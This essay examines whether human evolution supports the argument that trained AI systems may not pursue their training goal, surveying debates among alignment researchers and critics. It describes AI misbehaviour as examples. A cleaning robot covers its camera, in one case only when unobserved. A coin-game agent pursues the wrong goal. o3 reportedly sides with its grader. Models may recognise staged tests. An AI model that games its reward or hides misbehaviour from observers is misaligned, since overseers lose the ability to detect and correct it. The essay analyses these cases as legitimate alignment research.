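Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions accompanied by hints. The model earned a reward only for correct answers, whether or not they agreed with the hint. The equation closely accounted for changes in how much wrong hints swayed the model. The researchers say that a trait "hitchhikes" if training makes it more or less common although the reward function doesn't explicitly target it. Such a trait can still cause success, unlike the color of the green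 balls in Sober's toy, which reach the bottom only because they are small. If nine hints in ten are right, copying the hint is a good way to answer correctly, so on Sober's definition there is selection for copying.

The same problem affects their example from nature, the long tail of the male widowbird, which they say merely accompanies fitness. Yet when Malte Andersson glued extra feathers onto some males' tails in an experiment published in 1982, those males had more mating success, which is evidence that long tails helped cause it. So knowing what the reward formula mentions isn't enough to know what training selected for.

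The coin-game agent's designed function is to collect coins. Running to the right survived training because it took the agent to the end of the level, where the coin was. If we describe the habit's selected function narrowly, as reaching the end, an agent that runs past a coin resembles a rat drinking saccharin, because the habit still performs that function. The habit fails if we describe its selected function as getting coins. Under either description, the agent fails at its designed function.

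The two standards conflict more sharply for the cleaning robot that covers its camera. The robot is faulty by its developers' standard, but the habit does what training selected it to do. Neither account of function makes one standard override the other, and Garson similarly accepts that an antibody can have contrary functions. The developers can use the designed function to decide what to repair, and the selected function to predict that more training with the same reward will probably strengthen the habit.

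Developers can bring the two closer by changing the reward, or by training several robots and keeping only those that leave their cameras uncovered. The second method is another round of selection, this time by people who want clean floors. But they can select only on what they observe, so a robot that covers its camera only when nobody is in the room would pass.

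## Does the argument from evolution to AI need evolution to have a target?

People who worried about AI had evolution as an example of a selection process with unexpected results long before anyone could watch a trained agent run past a coin. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter* described inclusive fitness as evolution's "sole and absolute obsession". Yet nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and human brains don't check whether sex is likely to produce children before making it enjoyable.

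Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the comparison in 2022 in *A central AI alignment problem*. He predicts a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems begin to work well in areas far beyond their training but their alignment fails to carry over. He says our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When their descendants became able to reason about fitness, they invented condoms rather than start eating and having sex for the sake of fitness.

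The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Evolution optimised human beings for inclusive fitness.
2. Human beings don't pursue inclusive fitness, even now that they understand it.
3. Developers train AI systems by a process that resembles evolution in the relevant way.
4. Therefore an AI system trained to pursue X may not pursue X.

The first premise is false if optimising for something means intending it, and doubtful if it means reliably maximising it. But the argument may not need either version of the premise.

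Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". *IABIED Book Review* summarises the chapter's story about two aliens who try to predict what humans will want. One expects them to care only about fitness, while the other correctly expects them to care about things that used to go with fitness, such as tasty food. Humans later invent sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine Mink, a chatbot that a company trains to delight users so that they keep paying. A more powerful Mink might prefer strings of nonsense to happy customers, just as people can enjoy sucralose though their ancestors never tasted it.

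Sucralose is an awkward example. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that in countries with plenty of food, too much sugar makes people obese, which harms their health and fertility. A sweetener without calories may therefore help them have children. Sucralose looks like a failure if selection was for eating calories and a success if selection was for reproducing. As with the moths' wings, nothing in the history makes only one of these the real target.

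The book's conclusion, that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", is also much stronger than the fourth step above. One defender of the book replies to critics that the comparison with evolution supports only the claim that training and preferences are related in complicated ways. Yudkowsky and Soares reach the stronger conclusion by adding that some of the complications are hard to spot or fix, and that others will appear only after an AI has reflected on its aims or built new AIs. That is a fairer reading of the book, but it means the conclusion depends mostly on premises that human evolution does little to support.

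### What the moth breeder was selecting for

Sotala invented the moth breeder in 2023 to challenge the first premise. In one generation, the breeder raises the share of pale alleles from 0.6 to 0.675. If each moth that breeds passes on 100 alleles, each original pale allele leaves an average of 45 copies, and each dark one leaves 32.5.

Those two numbers are the alleles' fitnesses. Sotala finds it strange to say that the breeder was optimising for fitness. The breeder wanted pale moths, and the numbers measure how strongly the breeder's choices favoured paleness. Whatever a breeder picks will have the highest fitness because the breeder picked it.

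The calculation is the same if birds do the selecting, so Sotala draws the same conclusion about nature. In moths, selection favoured pale wings, then dark ones, then pale ones again. In humans, it favoured many separate desires, including desires to have sex, have children and look after them. People still have these desires, so on this view they have mostly remained aligned with what selection favoured.

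Leo Gao, an AI researcher, replied that the breeder, unlike the birds, could choose a colour at random, and the moths' fitness would then depend on that choice. In a wood, the bark determines which colour helps moths survive, and that colour spreads. Gao therefore thinks survival and reproduction are closer to being the target than any colour is.

Gao is right that the favoured colour doesn't change arbitrarily, although Sotala sometimes describes traits as being selected at random. But every trait that spreads by natural selection does so because its bearers leave more offspring, so a non-arbitrary change in colour can't show that offspring were the target.

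Another commenter showed that the two descriptions can fit the same history. Suppose a species lives through a cold period and then a warm one. Selection favours long fur and then short fur, but one could also say it favours "long fur if it is cold, otherwise short fur" throughout. Some animals do follow a rule like this. With enough further conditions, the rule would amount to doing whatever spreads one's genes. No dragonfly could follow that rule, because its brain is too small to work out what to do and a bigger brain would use too much energy. Animals have simpler rules that gave similar results in the past. Similarly, the commenter expects AI training to produce the simplest rule that matches what the developers want on the training examples.

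This argument is better than the original, and it doesn't require evolution to have a target. It relies on two facts: many rules can produce the same results in one set of conditions, and a selection process can't distinguish between those rules until their results differ.

### Is contraception good evidence?

Sotala also disputes the usual evidence for the second premise. In 2022 Yudkowsky listed contraception among the recent inventions that separated human behaviour from reproductive fitness. But people limited family size long before modern contraception, often by killing or abandoning infants. Among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, researchers in the 1980s found that 54 of 141 births had ended in infanticide. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family. Foragers generally have fewer children than farmers, who can put theirs to work. Sotala concludes that people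 have always weighed children against other things they want.

These facts weaken contraception as an example of a new break with the past, but they don't show that people pursue fitness. Limiting births can even increase fitness, since a forager who can carry only one small child might leave more surviving descendants by not raising a second. Testing whether people care about fitness itself requires cases where it clearly conflicts with something else they want.

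Soares offers several imaginary cases in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. In one, somebody proposes to replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food. Most people would refuse, and not because they had estimated how many descendants they would lose. In another, a couple's children plan to give up their DNA and live on in silicon. Soares doubts the parents would feel that almost everything valuable about their children was gone.

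*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 essay, replies to cases like the second one by distinguishing a stretch of DNA from a gene in Gregor Mendel's sense, a unit of heredity. Selection doesn't favour making as much DNA as possible. An animal could easily put extra copies of its genome in every cell, but that wouldn't give it more offspring like itself. If passing on traits is what matters, parents who want children like themselves do care about something close to fitness, and silicon children might count. This is a reasonable reply about the silicon children, but it doesn't explain why people would refuse to give up their enjoyment of scenery. The second premise is therefore true of most people, even if contraception is a poor way to show it.

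### A weak version and a strong version

In the exchange with Gao, Sotala came to think that people had been combining two arguments. In the weak version, a behaviour can persist after it stops having the effect that explains why it evolved. An AI system that pursues X in training might likewise stop pursuing X when its circumstances change. In the strong version, human behaviour has completely diverged from what evolution optimised for, so we should expect an AI's behaviour to diverge from its training goal until the goal is practically unrecognisable.

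Sotala accepts the weak version of the argument and rejects the strong one. He argues that human evolution might even be a little reassuring. Selection gave people a mixture of desires because it kept favouring different things. Developers can keep rewarding the same thing, so an AI system might keep its goal more reliably than people keep theirs.

Gao doubted that a changing environment makes such a difference. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, learned partly by playing versions of itself, so a tactic that beat weak opponents might earn rewards early in training but not after the opponents improved. Sotala answered that AlphaGo was still rewarded for winning, whereas selection can reverse completely, as it does for poison-making bacteria once all their competitors are resistant.

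Sotala's distinction is real, but it doesn't support much optimism. The reward in the coin game never changed, but the agents learned to run to the end of the level. Keeping the criterion constant removes one cause of mixed motives without ensuring that the system learns the motive its developers intended.

Gao also thought the weak version was enough to justify serious worry. Some human motives, such as curiosity and the fear of death, don't prescribe particular actions. People had hated disease for thousands of years before they could eradicate smallpox, and they did it with methods that no earlier generation had tried. An observer who had seen only their earlier actions could hardly have predicted the eradication. Sotala replied that people in the distant past would have understood the motive well and might have welcomed the result.

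Both of them can be right about smallpox. A familiar motive can lead to very unfamiliar actions once someone has new powers, which is a good reason to find out what motives an AI system has before giving it more power. But the example doesn't show that harmful motives are more likely. The strong version of the argument needs a reason to expect a large departure, and the weak version shows only that one is possible.

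### Have humans failed?

Jacob Cannell rejects the second premise's suggestion that something went wrong. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he measures a species' success by how many copies of its genes exist. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he says, humans score more than 10,000. He counts extinction as failure because he is comparing human evolution with a feared future in which AI wipes out humanity. If intelligence usually caused such failures, he argues, we might expect to find ruined cities built by intelligent dinosaurs that had stopped reproducing. He adds that some people deliberately try to leave many descendants, and that genes for this desire would have become more common if other motives had begun to fail.

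A commenter called TekhneMakre replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the size of the population. A gene that helps its carriers but makes everyone less fertile will take over, like defection in the prisoner's dilemma, even if the species then dies out. A gene that harms its carriers but makes everyone more fertile would disappear, even though it makes the population grow.

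Cannell answered that a gene which cut a population from a million to ten while spreading to every survivor would be an obvious failure. It would be a failure for the species, but the gene didn't spread by benefiting the species. He also argued that competition between groups limits such genes. It can, but it is usually slower than selection within a population, and it doesn't make selection favour genes for their total number of copies.

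TekhneMakre also objected, more generally, that if someone can run a large search, pick out an extraordinary result and then declare that the search was for results like that, no search can ever go wrong. Cannell's measure is open to this criticism because he chose it knowing how well humans would score.

Other measures favor other species. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* notes that bacteria and trees make up much more of life than humans do. A commenter there suggests ranking species by the energy they control, including energy from power stations and fuel, which would put humans first. Another commenter, on Cannell's essay, proposes total body mass, which would put cattle ahead of humans, though only because humans breed them. None of these measures is wrong, but natural selection gives no reason to treat any one of them as the standard.

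TekhneMakre's measure doesn't make humanity a failure either. The frequencies of the rival versions of a human gene always add up to 100 per cent, so the species as a whole can't do well or badly by this measure. TekhneMakre can still say that individual people often knowingly pass up chances to make their own genes more common. Cannell can accept this because he is counting results, not motives, and a species can become extremely numerous even if few of its members care about spreading their genes.

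For AI, the difference between results and motives matters in practice. A company might be satisfied with a system that reliably helps people for some reason of its own, but the company would need to know that reason to predict whether the help would continue in new circumstances. Neither the size of the human population nor the popularity of condoms is evidence of why an AI system helps people.

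### The argument without a target

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment and the brain, thinks that none of this dispute about success affects the basic argument. He separates two claims:

(a) If a learning algorithm has the reward function X, the models it produces won't necessarily desire X.

(b) This remains true even if a model fully understands X and understands that this algorithm produced it.

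Most animals illustrate the first claim, since they have no idea what inclusive fitness is. Byrnes gives humans as the only example of the second. Both claims are about what needn't happen, so one example is enough to establish either. They are also compatible with evidence that reinforcement learning made OpenAI's o3 increasingly side with its grader, since a model may come to seek reward even if it doesn't necessarily desire it.

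Calling inclusive fitness a reward function still makes natural selection sound more like a training program than it is. The argument can do without that, too, if "goal" becomes "criterion by which variants were kept":

1. Natural selection kept inherited variants according to how well they spread in the conditions of the time.
2. The variants it kept include some that helped to build minds with desires of their own.
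3. Many people with such minds understand the criterion but don't adopt it as an aim.
4. Therefore, keeping variants by a criterion doesn't guarantee that the resulting minds will aim at that criterion, even if they understand it.
5. Training an AI system also keeps or strengthens some variants according to a criterion.
6. Therefore, the use of a criterion in training doesn't by itself guarantee that the system will aim at it.

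The argument does not require evolution to want anything, maximise fitness or always favour the same traits. It would still work if fitness were only a measure, as Sotala says, and if humans were a great success, as Cannell says. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* does not object to a conclusion this weak.

The conclusion isn't trivial, because it rules out inferring a system's aims from its training formula alone. But it doesn't establish how likely the aims are to differ from the formula, how much they would differ, or whether a difference would be harmful. More evidence about human contraception can't show that a match is vanishingly unlikely rather than just not guaranteed.

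The argument from evolution to AI concerns only the gap between a criterion and the aims that result from it. AI can also have a gap between the criterion and what its developers intended. Evolution can't illustrate that second gap because nobody intended anything. Soares accepts that evolution can't want anything, but thinks this makes matters no better, since a powerful AI might find human wishes too incoherent to count as clear goals and not care about them anyway. But developers, unlike evolution, have intentions, and they can notice that a system is ignoring them and train it differently. They would lose that advantage if an AI became too powerful for anyone to correct, but that concern is about the AI's power, not about evolution.

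### Genomes, brains and dogs

Several critics attack the third premise, that training resembles evolution in the relevant way. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that the two differ in how much learning they keep. The animals in a generation together take billions of small learning steps during their lives. When they die, what they learned is lost, while differences in reproduction slightly change the balance of inherited traits. Pope argues that human abilities grew so suddenly because people began passing on much more of what they had learned, and that AI training can't make a sudden gain in the same way because it doesn't discard its learning like this.

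Byrnes replies that passing on ideas is only part of what people do. Mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, because they can judge which ideas make sense and build on the good ones. AI systems that could do this across many subjects might still improve very quickly. Byrnes and Pope disagree mostly about how fast abilities could grow. Even if Pope is entirely right about that, a trained system could still have the wrong aim.

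Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, raise an objection that also applies to aims. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and none of what an animal learns, whereas gradient descent can adjust every weight in a network. They therefore think training is more like human learning, which directly changes the connections that control behaviour. Someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will probably condemn it too, so in this case you do get what you train for.

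*IABIED Book Review* responds that training from human feedback has two levels, as evolution does. Developers first train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train the chatbot. The similarity is real, but the second stage still adjusts the chatbot's own weights, and developers can examine the chatbot and revise the reward model within weeks.

Barnett and colleagues are right that evolution had much cruder means of shaping a mind than gradient descent has, so natural selection's failure to produce people who care about fitness is weak evidence about what gradient descent can do. But fine control over a system's weights doesn't guarantee fine control over its aims. Gradient descent adjusted every weight in the coin-game agents, yet it couldn't train them to prefer the coin to the end of the level while the two were always in the same place.

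Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, suggested selective breeding as a better comparison. He thinks that if people carefully bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, their descendants would quite likely stay that way across the range of present human behaviour. The breeding might break down only at abilities far beyond that range. Breeders resemble developers because they choose the conditions and decide what to reward. Dogs are an encouraging example because they have lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

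A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered with the example of tigers. Their orange fur is conspicuous to people, but it still hides them from deer and antelope, which have trouble telling orange from green. Selection by an observer doesn't act on traits the observer can't see. Dog breeders have made similar mistakes, such as breeding pugs for flat faces that give them trouble breathing. The staff member argued that AI systems can vary in many more ways than dogs can, and that their developers know much less about which ways matter.

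A critic of this reply pointed out that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, so developers needn't worry about every strange solution that would pass their tests. That is a good reason not to assume that all possible aims are equally likely. But the tendency toward simplicity helps developers only when the simple solution is also the one they want, and running to the right is a very simple solution that they didn't want.

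Breeding is still the better comparison for judging whether developers will get what they want, because a breeder also wants something. Breeders can select for a trait they didn't intend, as the moth breeder working under a bad lamp does by selecting for shininess while intending paleness. An animal can also learn something different from what the breeder selected for, so a dog bred to be gentle might have learned to be gentle only when its owner is nearby. The comparison is more hopeful than the one with evolution, mainly because breeders can look at the results and try again.

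The philosopher Will MacAskill makes a similar point about AI developers, who can test a system in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave, and partly examine its internal workings. A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares objected that these advantages belong to the whole process of development, not to a single training run. That is true, but the systems people use are products of that whole process.

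### When there are real systems to study

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares arguing from evolution to AI with using past wars to estimate casualties. Most wars kill or injure fewer than a million people, which is a sensible starting point for guessing about the next war. But it would be absurd to use that figure to estimate the casualties of a war already under way, because even poor reports from that war would be better evidence. Similarly, the essay says that broad comparisons with evolution might reasonably have contributed to a guess about AI in 2005, but researchers can now train a system and see what it does in situations that weren't in its training.

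Barnett and colleagues agree that evidence from existing models should decide the matter. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer almost none for their main argument, and that a theory with consequences only for future superintelligent systems can't be tested. Millions of people use AI models every day in situations that weren't in the models' training, and rarely catch them plotting against anyone. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in much more capable systems, as one reader objected, but a theory about how training shapes aims should still have some consequences for the systems developers are training now.

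The evidence from those systems is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic described experiments on older Claude models. After they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test built on fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training models on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test scores too, but not the results of separate audits.

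Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These findings are compatible, since one concerns methods that worked and the other concerns what often happens. They fit the weak version of the argument from evolution, because training for good behaviour in one setting didn't always produce it elsewhere. They count equally against assuming that the original aim will always be lost and against Sotala's hope that steady selection for one thing will make it last. Nobody could have worked out from the evolution of human desires that advising others would improve a model's own conduct more broadly than practising on the test.

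Direct evidence is also limited. As one of the book's defenders points out, a tester could learn how somebody would behave as emperor of the galaxy only by giving them the galaxy or convincing them that they had it. Developers can increase a model's power gradually, or stage a situation in which it seems to have a great deal, but a capable model may recognise the staging. Human evolution is at least a real case of minds that came to have far more options than their ancestors did. However, it is only one case, and no developers were there to test those minds along the way.
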